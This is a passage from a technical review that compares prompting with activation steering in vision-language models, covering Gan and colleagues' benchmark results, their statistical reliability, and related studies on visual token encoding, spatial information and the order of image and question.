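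CLEVR accounts for just over half of the total gain from mean shift. Without CLEVR, the average gain from mean shift falls from 7.6 to about 4.6 points, and the average gain from prompting falls from 1.0 to about 0.6. Idefics3 contributes most to the CLEVR gain, rising from 59.8% to 94.0%, or 154 more correct answers out of 450.

That jump is far too large to be chance, but it is strange. Although the steering vector wasn't derived from CLEVR, the fine-tuning data for Idefics3 included almost 700,000 CLEVR questions with their answers, plus about 790,000 from a related arithmetic dataset. Yet the unmodified model did worse on CLEVR than on Super-CLEVR, which is supposed to be harder. Gan and colleagues call this curious, and suggest that VLMs may have "latent counting abilities" that they don't use on pictures until someone steers them.

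Their suggestion fits the training data well, since a model with that much practice ought to be able to count CLEVR shapes. It would also mean that steering fixed a problem specific to this model on this test, so there would be no reason to expect a 34-point gain elsewhere. A sample of the wrong answers would help show whether the model miscounted, such as by answering five for six shapes, or gave answers in a form that the scoring does not accept.

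The BLINK results add very little evidence. Each model answered 97 questions, so the two prompting gains of 1.0 percentage point each represent one more correct answer. Each question has two options, so guessing would score about 50% on average. PaliGemma2-3B scored below that both before mean shift (41.2%) and after it (44.3%).

The results on the new datasets also contradict one of the conclusions from CV-Bench, where steering had helped more with spatial relations than with counting. Gan and colleagues suggested that this was because counting may need a view of the whole scene. On the new datasets, mean shift gained an average of about 4.6 points on the spatial tests and 11.9 on the counting tests. Even on Super-CLEVR, the gain was 4.3 points, about the same as the spatial average.

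### Which of these differences are reliable

Gan and colleagues ran significance tests for What'sUp-A and CLEVR, the two datasets with the largest gains. For each method they computed a 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true change. These are the results for prompting and mean shift:

| Dataset | Model | Prompting | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| What'sUp-A | PaliGemma2-3B | −5.6 to −1.4 | +8.9 to +17.0 |
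| | PaliGemma2-10B | −0.3 to +5.3 | +3.6 to +9.5 |
| | Idefics3-8B | −0.3 to +3.4 | −4.7 to +4.2 |
| CLEVR | PaliGemma2-3B | +0.7 to +4.7 | +11.1 to +18.4 |
| | PaliGemma2-10B | −0.2 to +4.2 | +8.7 to +15.6 |
| | Idefics3-8B | +2.2 to +8.4 | +29.1 to +39.1 |

Mean shift produces a reliable gain in five of the six cases and prompting in two. Prompting also produces a reliable loss on What'sUp-A with PaliGemma2-3B ($p = 0.004$), which is the experiment's only good evidence that a prompt made a VLM worse. Gan and colleagues mark this result as not significant, apparently because they were looking only for improvements.

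The reported gains for PaliGemma2-10B on CLEVR are slightly inconsistent. Prompting gains 2.0 points and mean shift gains 12.0 in the significance tests, but the main results list gains of 0.0 for prompting and 9.8 for mean shift. The difference barely affects the averages.

### Steering got more help than prompting

The experiment tried 96 steering settings for each of three choices of tokens, or 288 for each kind of vector, but only 30 prompts. The settings also differed from one another far more than the prompts did. The larger search didn't inflate the test scores, because it didn't include the final questions, but it gave more chances of finding a steering setting that worked.

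Gan and colleagues also tuned steering on the new datasets but left the prompt unchanged. For each dataset, they used a small validation set to decide whether to steer the visual tokens, the text tokens or both. This set had 50 questions for What'sUp and CLEVR and 25 for BLINK and Super-CLEVR.

This is probably only a small advantage. With 25 questions, one answer changes the accuracy by 4 points, so the choice must often have been close to random. They scored the methods on the remaining questions, except apparently for Idefics3 on Super-CLEVR. Its scores there, such as 66.5%, are possible with 200 questions but not with the 175 that should have been left, so they may include the validation questions.

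A fairer test would have used those same validation questions to choose among, say, the three best prompts. This might not have changed the results much, but it would have removed an easy objection.

The instruction-following problem looks more serious. Across the five new datasets, prompting changed accuracy by an average of −0.1 points on PaliGemma2-3B, +1.2 on PaliGemma2-10B and +2.0 on Idefics3, the only one of the three with an instruction-tuned backbone. Three models are too few to settle the question, and they differ in many other ways, but this is the order one would expect if prompts failed partly because the models were bad at following them.

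### What survives

The main comparison holds up for the prompts that Gan and colleagues tried. Mean shift did better than prompting in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and in 11 of 12 without CLEVR. The exception is Idefics3 on What'sUp-A, where both changes could be due to chance. The uneven search could explain part of this lead, but it seems unlikely to explain the 16-point gap on What'sUp-A with PaliGemma2-3B.

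We can also be fairly confident that telling these models to focus on positions or numbers does little. In the six cases with confidence intervals, the highest plausible gain from a prompt is 8.4 points, on the same odd CLEVR test where steering gained 34 points. Elsewhere it is about 5 points at most.

The average of 7.6 points and any ranking of the three kinds of vector are much less certain. Mean shift has the best average, but the SAE vector beats it on What'sUp-A, by 7.5 points to 6.3. The CV-Bench results can't support any claim about counting. Accuracy alone also doesn't show whether the gains depend on the picture, so Liao, Shen and Cao (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, recommend repeating such tests with a blank grey image.

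The experiment provides much less support for the broader claim that prompting fails on VLMs. It covers only one style of prompt, and the models had no room to reason before answering. It also covers only three models, all with at most 10 billion parameters, and two of them had a backbone without instruction tuning.

Gan and colleagues think the contrast with AxBench most likely arises because the models and tasks are multimodal, and text prompts are not enough to make a VLM understand images better. They give this explanation in a single sentence and did not test it. A test would require, at the least, asking a model the same kind of question in words alone and checking whether the prompts start to help.

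## Whether the gap comes from images or from the kind of task

Even if both papers' results are correct, the contrast between them could come from the tasks rather than the images. Wu and colleagues wanted models to mention something, while Gan and colleagues wanted them to answer questions correctly. The instruction "mention baseball" contains everything a model needs to comply. "Emphasize objects' positions relative to each other" adds nothing, because the question is already about positions, and a model that misjudges where the cup is will probably misjudge it again after the reminder. If the tasks explain the contrast, reminders like this should be just as useless on a text-only exam.

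The two papers cover only behavior with text and accuracy with images. To test the sceptic's view, we also need evidence on accuracy with text and behavior with images. That evidence comes from separate studies with different models and metrics, so it shows the direction of an effect better than its size.

### Accuracy without images

In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) gave instruction-tuned models from four families 2,410 questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects such as law, medicine and mathematics. They put a line like "You are a lawyer" or "You are talking to a fireman" before each question. None of the 162 roles they tried raised accuracy significantly compared with asking the question alone, and some lowered it.

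The roles did change individual answers. Picking the best role for each question would give a much higher score, but the automatic methods Zheng and colleagues tried for this often did no better than picking at random. Choosing the best of Gan and colleagues' thirty prompts has the same problem.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, tested more colorful appeals on five models from 2024 and 2025. The closest to a "pay attention" prompt is "This is very important to my career!" Others offer a $1,000 tip or threaten to kick a puppy. The researchers asked 198 PhD-level science questions and 100 engineering questions, each 25 times per prompt, so their averages are much less noisy than those from Gan and colleagues' 150 questions. Most appeals had little or no effect. The only large gain, nearly 10 points, came from a long story about a mother's cancer treatment,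 and only for Gemini 2.0 Flash on the engineering questions.

Here too, accuracy on single questions changed a lot, rising by up to 36 points and falling by up to 35. *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report by the same team, found that replacing "Please" with "I order you" could shift GPT-4o's accuracy on one question by 60 points, yet the shifts cancelled out over the full set. So these prompts influence a model's answers, but they don't push it towards the right answer more often than away from it.

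*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) offers the most direct comparison because it covers both kinds of score with the same prompts. It reports that detailed expert roles improved text-only models in five of eight categories on MT-Bench, where a judge rates open-ended replies, but lowered accuracy in all four subject groups on MMLU. MT-Bench ratings partly reflect correctness, so the two scores don't completely separate behavior from accuracy, but the split appears in tasks without images.

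*Principled Personas* (2025), however, concludes that expert roles often helped or made no difference and only occasionally did harm, while irrelevant details such as a name or a favorite color frequently lowered scores. None of these studies tested a prompt like Gan and colleagues', which points to a specific part of the problem. Still, the general results are similar in that a short sentence with no new information usually improves accuracy very little.

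The sceptic's argument also requires steering to beat such a prompt on text, and in at least one case it does. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model solved 60.8% of the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics test. Telling it to "use less reflection" raised this to 67.2%, while a steering vector against reflection raised it to 78.4%. The test cut replies off at 4,096 tokens, and steering shortened the average reply from 1,547 words to 1,008, so more replies may have reached an answer before the cutoff. The comparison also covers only a few wordings of the prompt. Even so, the methods rank in the same order as in Gan and colleagues' experiment, on a task without images.

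A different kind of prompt reverses that order. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) compares steering and prompting on mathematics problems in Gemma-2 2B and 9B, the backbones of Gan and colleagues' two PaliGemma 2 models. Steering raised accuracy, but a prompt with eight worked examples of step-by-step reasoning scored much higher on every dataset. One steering vector brought the 9B model to 58.7% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, by making it start its replies with "First", and typing "First" by hand gave nearly the same score.

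On text tasks, how much prompting improves accuracy depends heavily on the kind of prompt. Short appeals do little, and steering can beat them, but worked examples can beat steering. Gan and colleagues tested only short reminders.

### Behavior with images

*SteerVLM* (Siyakumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on a task similar to AxBench's, but with an image. The model had to describe the image, or write a short story about it, from the point of view of someone with a certain belief, such as "Learning new skills is overwhelming." It had to convey this belief without stating it or mentioning the opposite belief.

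Their steering method uses a small extra network rather than a fixed vector. The network, which has 0.14% as many parameters as the VLM, reads the hidden states for the wanted belief, the unwanted belief and the current token, and calculates an adjustment at each layer. They trained it on replies written by Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger VLM. A judge then marked each reply on ten yes-or-no criteria, giving a score between 0 and 1.

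The trained network scored 0.78, compared with 0.57 for a written prompt and 0.35 for a prompt with one example. On a smaller test, the network scored 0.71 and six other steering methods scored between 0.47 and 0.57. The best of the six resembles mean shift.

Those middling scores are worse than they look, because only four of the ten criteria depend on whether the belief comes across. The other six cover qualities such as clear writing, cautious wording and not inventing details, so a careful caption that ignored the belief could pass all six and score 0.6. The prompt and the simpler steering methods may therefore have had hardly any effect. In one example, the prompt was supposed to make learning seem overwhelming, but the model described a man on stage as possibly "expressing excitement or enthusiasm." The prompt template names the unwanted belief to forbid it, which may have backfired.

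This result is a problem for the sceptic, who would expect prompting to do well whenever the goal is to control behavior, but it is weak evidence that images cause the gap. Siyakumar and colleagues generated their training replies by giving Qwen2.5-VL-72B the same kind of prompt, so a stronger VLM could evidently follow such prompts with an image in the input. LLaVA-1.5-7B may be too weak to follow such a complicated instruction. The comparison also favored the trained network over prompting, because the VLM that judged it had written the network's training replies.

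| | Behavior | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Text only** | Wu and colleagues: prompting clearly beats mean shift, SAE vectors and linear probes | Zheng and colleagues and Meincke and colleagues: short prompts add little. Elsewhere, steering beats a short instruction on one mathematics test, and worked examples beat steering on others |
| **With an image** | Siyakumar and colleagues: a trained steering network beats prompting, and simpler steering scores about the same as prompting | Gan and colleagues: short prompts add about 1 point on average, and mean shift adds 7.6 |

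Accuracy looks similar in both rows, as the sceptic predicted. Behavior differs between the rows, but the models in those two cells are too different for the comparison to be conclusive.

### PaliGemma 2 was not built to follow instructions

A third possible explanation is that the two PaliGemma 2 models Gan and colleagues used have backbones without instruction tuning. Steiner and colleagues meant PaliGemma 2 as a starting point for further training. They trained it on captioning, reading text in images, answering short questions, and locating and outlining objects, but not on conversations. They describe instruction tuning as a separate trend in the field that makes models more user-friendly.

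PaliGemma 2 finetunes the model for spatial reasoning. On a test of true-or-false statements about where objects are in a picture, the finetuned 3B model scored 81.6% and the 10B model 86.8%, compared with 95.4% for people. Beyer and colleagues also intended the first PaliGemma to be finetuned, calling it a "versatile base VLM."

The ready-to-use "mix" versions have the same difficulty, because they too expect fixed templates such as "answer en" followed by a question. Their training prompts probably rarely or never included a sentence about emphasizing relative positions.

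Gan and colleagues' experiment therefore differs from AxBench in three ways: the input, the task and, for two of the three models, whether the model has learned to follow instructions. Running AxBench on Gemma 2 without instruction tuning would be an easy way to find out how much the last difference matters. If prompting lost most of its lead there, it would be hard to attribute its weakness in PaliGemma 2 to images.

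### The same fact as a picture and as a sentence

The experiment by Li and colleagues comes closest to a controlled comparison. They kept the model, question and instruction the same and changed only whether a piece of evidence appeared as a picture or a sentence. All six of their VLMs are instruction-tuned, so the PaliGemma problem does not apply.

The benchmark has 3,049 examples, each of which contradicts common knowledge. In one, a picture shows the Eiffel Tower surrounded by desert, and a sentence states the same thing. The model gets either the picture or the sentence, an instruction to "consider only" that evidence or to "ignore" it, and the question "What is the Eiffel Tower surrounded by?" The right answer is "desert" under the first instruction and "city" under the second.

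A model earns credit for an example only if it gets both right:

$$\text{PairAcc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[p(e_i \mid \text{consider}) > p(k_i \mid \text{consider})\big] \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[p(k_i \mid \text{ignore}) > p(e_i \mid \text{ignore})\big]$$

Here $e_i$ is the answer that fits the evidence, $k_i$ is the answer from general knowledge, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose a model gives "desert" a probability of 0.6 and "city" 0.1 under "consider only", so the first bracket is 1. Under "ignore" it gives "desert" 0.4 and "city" 0.3, so the second bracket is 0, and so is the product. The instruction lowered the probability of "desert", but not enough to change the preferred answer. A model unaffected by the instruction would score 0 on the whole benchmark.

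These are the average results for the six models, in percent:

| | Picture | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Right under both instructions (paired accuracy) | 14.7 | 43.4 |
| Right when told to consider only the evidence | 45.7 | 73.9 |
| Right when told to ignore the evidence | 68.9 | 69.5 |

The same instruction correctly changes the model's preferred answer about three times as often when the evidence is a sentence than when it is a picture. Nearly all of the difference comes from following the evidence, since ignoring a picture is no harder for the model than ignoring a sentence.

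Subtracting the first row from the other two gives the share of examples in which the models prefer the same answer under both instructions. They prefer the evidence's answer both times in about 31% of all examples, with little difference between pictures and sentences. They prefer the general-knowledge answer both times in 54% of all examples with pictures, but only 26% with sentences. So the typical failure with pictures is to say that the Eiffel Tower is in a city, even when the picture shows it in a desert and the instruction is to consider only the picture.

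The gap is larger in the bigger model of each family:

| Model family | Gap in the smaller model | Gap in the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (3B and 7B) | 9.1 points | 20.6 points |
| Qwen3.5 (4B and 9B) | 18.0 points | 55.8 points |
| Gemma 4 (E2B and E4B) | 26.8 points | 41.5 points |

AxBench showed something similar on text, where prompting improved a lot from the 2B model to the 9B one. As models get bigger, their ability to follow instructions may improve faster for text than for images. But the range of sizes here is narrow, with the largest model at 9 billion parameters, so the trend would need testing before it could be extended to the strongest VLMs of 2026.

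### Why the sentence has an advantage

Li and colleagues warn that the sentence condition is an upper bound and not a fair match for the picture. A model can copy the answer word for word from the sentence, but it has to recognize a desert in the picture first. Some of the 29-point gap must therefore come from difficulty in reading the image, which has little to do with whether instructions work.

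The results by type of question suggest that this matters a lot:

| Type of question | Picture | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Color | 32.8 | 49.1 |
| Surroundings and similar facts | 20.8 | 50.0 |
| Counting | 2.8 | 60.4 |
| Weight | 0.5 | 29.2 |

The gap is 16 points for color, the easiest property to read from a picture, and nearly 58 points for counting. A sentence can state that an animal has five legs, but a model given a picture has to find and count them. The weight questions show a balance scale with, for example, a pencil outweighing a basketball, so the model must also interpret the scale.

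To find out whether the models had lost the visual information, Li and colleagues tried to reconstruct the pictures from the hidden states. They took the visual tokens after the last layer of an unmodified VLM and fed them through a small connecting network into an image generator. They trained the network and generator only on real photographs, so neither could learn to expect animals with the wrong number of legs. Then they tried to reconstruct pictures of such animals. The three VLMs they tested answered almost every question about these pictures incorrectly.

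Two people checked the redrawn pictures and found the unusual number of legs in 93.4% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 97.8% for both Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma 4 E2B. In smaller tests on color, size and weight, the figures were between 92% and 98%. Li and colleagues conclude that the models have the visual evidence but fail to use it.

That conclusion is partly right, because the information survives all the way through the backbone, so a damaged or missing image can't explain these errors. But the visual tokens may preserve the outline of each of an animal's five legs without the model ever counting them, and that missing step could still be a visual one. Li and colleagues come close to this view in an appendix, where they attribute the differences between question types to "visual access to the evidence," which doesn't fit well with their main claim.

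### A learned vector beats the instruction

Li and colleagues also compared the instruction with steering. They first finetuned each model to obey the two instructions, using 1,136 examples about surroundings and similar facts. Activation patching (swapping in attention outputs from a run with the opposite instruction) showed them which layers decide between the evidence and general knowledge. At the last of these layers they learned a single direction $u$ of length 1, and used it to edit the hidden state at the last token of the input in the original, unfinetuned models:

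$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u + c\,u$$

The edit replaces the hidden state's component along $u$ with a fixed value $c$. One value of $c$ makes the model favor the evidence and another makes it favor general knowledge, so the prompt needs no instruction.

| Method | Picture | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 14.7 | 43.4 |
| Random direction, no instruction | 5.9 | – |
| Learned direction, no instruction | 37.7 | 53.3 |
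| Finetuning, with the instruction | 52.7 | 86.3 |

The random direction is a control that Gan and colleagues' main results lack. The models did worse with it than with the written instruction, so the 23-point gain for pictures depends on using the right direction rather than just disturbing the model. Under a stricter scoring rule that requires the exact expected answer, paired accuracy for pictures was 8.2% with the instruction, 17.9% with the learned direction and 35.9% with finetuning.

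Steering also beats the instruction by about 10 points when the evidence is a sentence, so its advantage does not require images. But the gain is more than twice as large with images, as we would expect if they made instructions less effective.

Only part of this carries over to Gan and colleagues' vectors. They computed theirs from short sentences about a concept, while Li and colleagues trained theirs on correct answers, which is a big advantage over a fixed written instruction. Li and colleagues also edit at the position that produces the answer, so their edit could work by changing which of two available answers the model gives. Gan and colleagues deliberately avoided that position. Finally, the models had to answer immediately, and they might do better on some of the counting and weight questions if they could reason in writing first.

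### Carrying a task from words to pictures

Luo, Darrell and Bar (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, studied another way images can interfere with prompting. They gave three VLMs five examples of a task, such as "Greece : Athens" for naming capitals, and then a picture to apply it to, such as another country's flag. In ordinary few-shot prompting, the examples and the picture go into one input.

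Their alternative uses a task vector, which is the hidden state at the position just before the answer, after the model has read the examples. They saved that vector, gave the model the picture without any examples, and put the vector in at the same layer and position. The accuracy below, in percent, is an average over six tasks:

| Model | Text examples in the prompt | Vector from text examples | Image examples in the prompt | Vector from image examples |
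|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 18 | 32 | – | – |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 9 | 31 | 18 | 20 |
| Idefics2 | 18 | 51 | 43 | 31 |

Always giving the most common answer among the examples would score 14%, so the text examples in the prompt barely helped. The vector is a compressed version of those examples and contains less information, yet it worked much better in all three models.

Luo and colleagues say that this advantage is unique to the cross-modal case, where the examples are in words and the question is a picture. The evidence for that claim comes mostly from Idefics2, where prompting with image examples beats the vector by 12 points. Mantis-Fuyu gives it little support, since the vector is still 2 points ahead with image examples. They also report no prompting result for text examples with text questions, which is the most obvious comparison.

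If this explanation is right, prompting suffers when a model has to apply words to a picture, as Gan and colleagues' prompts require, and not simply because the input contains an image. But the two studies found different kinds of failure. Given the flag, Luo and colleagues' models tended to caption the picture or repeat the input because they hadn't inferred that they should name a capital. Gan and colleagues' models had an explicit question and usually answered it sensibly. When Luo and colleagues used more ordinary tasks, such as naming the color of a man's shirt, with full image descriptions as the text examples, most of the gap disappeared, with prompting reaching 63% and the vector 69%.

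They also tested a behavior, switching a model from one task to another. The user asked one thing about a picture while the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message, asked for something else. For three of the four kinds of task, such as inventing a title or answering a different question about the picture, the system prompt made practically no difference. A vector computed from the same instruction got the model to attempt the new task in 36% to 65% of cases. Prompting did poorly here, but it also has trouble on text when it conflicts with the user's request, as the RePS results showed.

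Task vectors from the text-only backbones worked in the VLMs at least as well as the VLMs' own (52% against 51% in Idefics2, and 37% against 32% in LLaVA-1.5). Training on images had evidently left these directions mostly intact, which supports the premise of Gan and colleagues' experiment.

### How much of the gap belongs to images

Images probably account for less than half of the gap, though the scores are too different to calculate a share. The easiest part to explain without images is why short reminders fail to raise accuracy, since similar prompts do about as little on written exams. In PaliGemma 2, the instruction-following problem may account for some of the rest. Steering also outperforms a short instruction on text, both in mathematics and in Li and colleagues' sentence condition.

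Images do seem to contribute to the gap. With the models, questions and instructions held fixed, replacing a sentence with a picture cut paired accuracy by 29 points, and by 16 points for color, where recognition is least likely to be the problem. The color figure better estimates how much images weaken an instruction, but it may still be too high because the sentence reveals the answer. It also isn't comparable to Gan and colleagues' 7.6-point gain from mean shift, because it measures whether a model switches between two answers on request, while theirs measures whether a model finds the right answer.

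Explanations based on the image therefore only need to account for why a picture so often fails to change a model's usual answer when a sentence with the same content would have changed it. This is a narrower question than the contrast with AxBench suggests.

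## The view that the image is encoded before the prompt can affect it

One explanation for a picture's weak influence on the answer is that the model turns the picture into vectors before the prompt can have any effect, and the prompt can't change those vectors afterward.

Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues (2026) note in *Steerable Visual Representations* that most vision-language architectures encode the image before text can affect it. If the image comes before the prompt and the backbone uses a causal mask, the backbone also computes the visual tokens without using the prompt. The prompt can then change only how later tokens use the image, while steering can edit the visual tokens directly. On this view, that difference explains why steering helps when prompting doesn't.

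Most VLMs do encode the image before the prompt can affect it, but this doesn't fully explain why prompting fails, because text-only models also process earlier text without access to a later prompt. If a user pastes in a page of text and then asks a question, the causal mask prevents the model from using the question when it processes the page. The model still answers questions about the page and follows instructions about it. So encoding the image first can't be enough to make prompting fail. The visual tokens must also have a problem, such as missing details or a format that the model can't easily use when it processes later words.

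### Details lost in the encoder or the projector

If the encoder or projector discards a detail, no later instruction can recover it. This concern goes back at least to *Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong and colleagues, 2024). *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) cites that paper among studies showing that weaknesses in CLIP, a widely used vision encoder, carry over to the VLMs built on it.

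*Lost in Embeddings* examines the projector in three VLMs. For each picture, it finds the most similar other pictures, first using the encoder's vectors and then using the projected ones. Only about half of these neighbors stay the same in LLaVA and Idefics2, and about a tenth in Qwen2.5-VL.

Different neighbors aren't necessarily worse, though. The researchers also used the vectors to search for pictures of the same bird species. The projector lowered the search score from 21.8% to 17.2% in LLaVA and from 30.8% to 25.3% in Idefics2. In Qwen2.5-VL, where the neighbors had changed most, it raised the score from 11.7% to 26.4%.

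A second test looked for information lost from particular parts of an image. The researchers trained a network to rebuild the encoder's vectors from the projected ones, patch by patch, and treated a large error as a sign of lost information. In one example, LLaVA had to read the fifth number in a photograph, an 8, and answered "18". Patches showing the 8 were among the ten hardest to rebuild. Across a whole set of questions, larger errors in the relevant patches were correlated with wrong answers in LLaVA and Idefics2, but not in Qwen2.5-VL. *Lost in Embeddings* acknowledges that a large error could also mean that the rebuilding network was not good enough.

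The projector in PaliGemma 2 is unlikely to lose image information. It is a single matrix that maps vectors to longer ones, and another matrix can normally undo that mapping. Idefics3 merges neighboring patches and could lose more.

A bigger problem with using lost detail to explain the gap between prompting and steering is that steering can't restore lost detail either. A vector averaged from sentences like "The cat is on the table" contains nothing about where the cup is in a particular photograph. So when steering corrects an answer other than by luck, the necessary detail must have survived encoding. This fits the reconstruction test in *Seeing or Knowing?*, where the redrawn pictures nearly always kept the unusual number of legs that the models had failed to report.

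### Visual tokens that do not yet resemble words

The image's details might survive encoding but in a form that the backbone can't use at first. To test this, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues built a VLM from a CLIP encoder and Gemma-2-2B (*How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, 2025). They trained only the projector, so the backbone remained exactly the text-only model and they could use SAEs made for it.

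A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on text should reconstruct a hidden state accurately from a few features if that state resembles the hidden states of words. The SAEs reconstructed the hidden states of visual tokens poorly in the early layers and well only from around layer 18 of 26. The strongest features also began to match the content of the picture at about that depth, as judged by GPT-4o. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that the image encoder's output is a poor fit for the early layers of a language model.

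Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same late match in Gemma but not in Llama-3.1-8B, where the visual tokens never came to resemble text at any layer. They then trained projectors with an extra penalty for visual tokens that a text SAE can't rebuild:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell \in M} \big\lVert \mathrm{SAE}_\ell(h^{(\ell)}) - h^{(\ell)} \big\rVert^2$$

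The first term is the usual loss for predicting the right words, and $M$ is the set of layers where the penalty applies. With the penalty, the visual tokens resembled text from the start, and their strongest features matched the picture more than three times as often on average.

If the mismatch were causing many wrong answers, removing it should have consistently raised accuracy. Removing it raised accuracy on most benchmarks for Llama-3.1-8B, but generally lowered it slightly for Gemma-2-2B, and the results for Gemma-2-9B depended on the encoder. So a visual token can be usable even if it is unlike any word.

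These experiments kept the backbone frozen, whereas PaliGemma 2's developers trained the whole model on images, which may make the match occur at an earlier layer. Gan and colleagues got their best spatial result on PaliGemma2-3B by steering at layer 5, well before layer 18. Either a vector made from text already suits the visual tokens at layer 5, or it acts mostly through the text tokens.

### The encoder supplies most of the spatial information

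The strongest evidence that the early stages matter comes from Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*. They gave five VLMs simple pictures, such as three colored squares in a row, and asked for the color of the square to the left of the middle one.

Linear probes on the visual tokens, taken straight after the projector, classified a square's position as left, middle or right with almost perfect accuracy. They also assigned positions to the empty background, labelling the strip above and below the left square as "left", so information about where objects are extends well beyond the objects themselves.

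To test whether the models use the position information in the visual tokens, Cui and colleagues replaced the tokens of the left and right strips with those from a second picture. They chose the second picture so that the colors stayed in place and only the position information moved. Qwen2-VL-7B then named the color of the wrong square. Replacing only the squares' tokens, without the background, didn't reliably change the answer.

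They also removed all position information from the visual tokens. Accuracy on the squares fell from 100% to 60% in Qwen2-VL-7B and from 98% to 57% in Gemma-3-4B, where chance is 33%. The models stayed above chance because the backbone inferred some positions in its middle layers. In Pixtral-12B, the backbone seems to infer nearly all of the positions, and Pixtral was also by far the worst at the task, scoring 55% on the unaltered squares.

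So in most of these models the main source of spatial information is a network that never receives the prompt. Cui and colleagues then tried to strengthen that information in ordinary photographs by adding the probes' directions to every visual token. They call this amplification, but the addition is the same for every token, so it contains no information about where any particular object is. In that respect it resembles Gan and colleagues' spatial vector.

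The models had to choose between left and right or between above and below. Each question appeared twice with the options in opposite orders, and both answers had to be right, so guessing would score 25%. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Qwen2-VL-2B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 60.0 | 52.7 |
| Amplification, best strength for each question | 82 | 72 |
| Amplification, one strength, only wrong answers retested | 77 | 65 |
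| Random directions, one strength, only wrong answers retested | 65 | 56 |
| Amplification, one strength, every question retested | 70.9 | 53.6 |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 75.2 | 46.4 |

The headline result, that amplification corrects 40% of Gemma's errors and 54.5% of Qwen's, is in the second row. That row uses whichever strength fixes each question, which nobody could choose without knowing the answers. The second, third and fourth rows also assume that no correct answer becomes wrong. When every question was retested, amplification fixed about 65 of Qwen's wrong answers and made 17 correct ones wrong, a net improvement of 11 points. On Gemma, it fixed about 47 and made 43 wrong.

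Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out its reasoning before answering, worked better than amplification on Qwen but hurt performance on Gemma. The timing explanation doesn't easily explain the Qwen result, because a written instruction worked better than directly editing the visual tokens.

The results for the larger Qwen models are even harder to reconcile with this view. Qwen2-VL-7B got 96% of these photograph questions right without any help, and Qwen3-VL-8B got 99%. Their encoders don't receive the question either. That may limit the models in other ways, but it doesn't stop a VLM from telling left from right in an ordinary photograph.

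### Moving the question in front of the image

If visual tokens are less useful because they have no access to the question, putting the question before the image should help, since they can then attend to it even under a causal mask.

Two teams tried putting the question before the image in July 2026, and it made most models worse. Gupta and Gandelsman (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, tested three VLMs on three sets of multiple-choice questions, and scores fell by 6 to 26 points in all nine combinations. The largest drop was for InternVL2-8B on MMStar, whose questions require the picture. The model scored 61.6% with the image first, 35.5% with the question first, and 29.2% with no image, so putting the question first removed most of the benefit of having the picture.

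Abhinandan and colleagues tested five VLMs on NaturalBench, which groups related questions and gives credit only if the model answers the whole group correctly. These are the percentages of groups:

| Model | Image first | Question first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.1 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.7 | 10.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 35.5 | 27.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 12.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 22.6 | 23.2 |

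LLaVA-1.5 scored zero because it answered "Yes" to everything. Gemma-3-27B was unaffected, perhaps because it is the largest of the five or because its visual tokens can attend to each other in both directions.

The question did reach the visual tokens. Abhinandan and colleagues compared the visual tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B with those from the image alone, using a similarity score where 1 means the same direction. The average was 0.91 with the question last and 0.86 with it first, and the most affected patches fell to 0.62. (The 0.91 isn't 1 because a system prompt came before the image in both cases.)

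Abhinandan and colleagues also converted each patch's final hidden state into the closest word. For a question about whether an adult is chasing a child, patches that gave "boy" and "running" when the question came last gave "ahead" and "chase" when it came first. The model answered correctly only when the question came last. They interpret this as better perception that the model later fails to use. But "chase" comes from the question, so the patch's hidden state may reflect the question's wording without representing the scene any more accurately.

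They attribute the lower scores to the question being too far from the answer. To test this, they stopped the answer position from attending to either the question or the image. With the question last, blocking the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 points and blocking the image had no effect. With the question first, blocking the question had no effect and blocking the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. The model was only about 58% accurate on these yes-or-no questions, so its accuracy had little room to fall, but blocking random text of the same length had almost no effect.

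Gupta and Gandelsman also corrected many of the errors without changing the visual tokens, by copying the hidden state at the last position from an image-first run into a question-first run. This worked from around layer 18 but did very little in earlier layers. The result is less informative than it looks, because by layer 18 the last position may already hold most of the answer.

Moving the question changes two things at once. It lets the visual tokens draw on the question, and it takes the question away from the answer. A fairer test repeats the question, with one copy before the image and one after. Compared with the ordinary image-first layout, the main difference is then that the visual tokens have access to the question. Abhinandan and colleagues ran this layout, and another that repeats both image and question:

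| Model | Test | Question, image | Image, question | Question, image, question | Image, question, image, question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | NaturalBench | 27.0 | 35.1 | 35.0 | 37.4 |
| | Winoground | 22.3 | 31.8 | 37.5 | 40.3 |
| | POPE | 87.0 | 89.1 | 88.4 | 88.9 |
| | VQAv2 | 81.1 | 83.4 | 82.1 | 83.8 |
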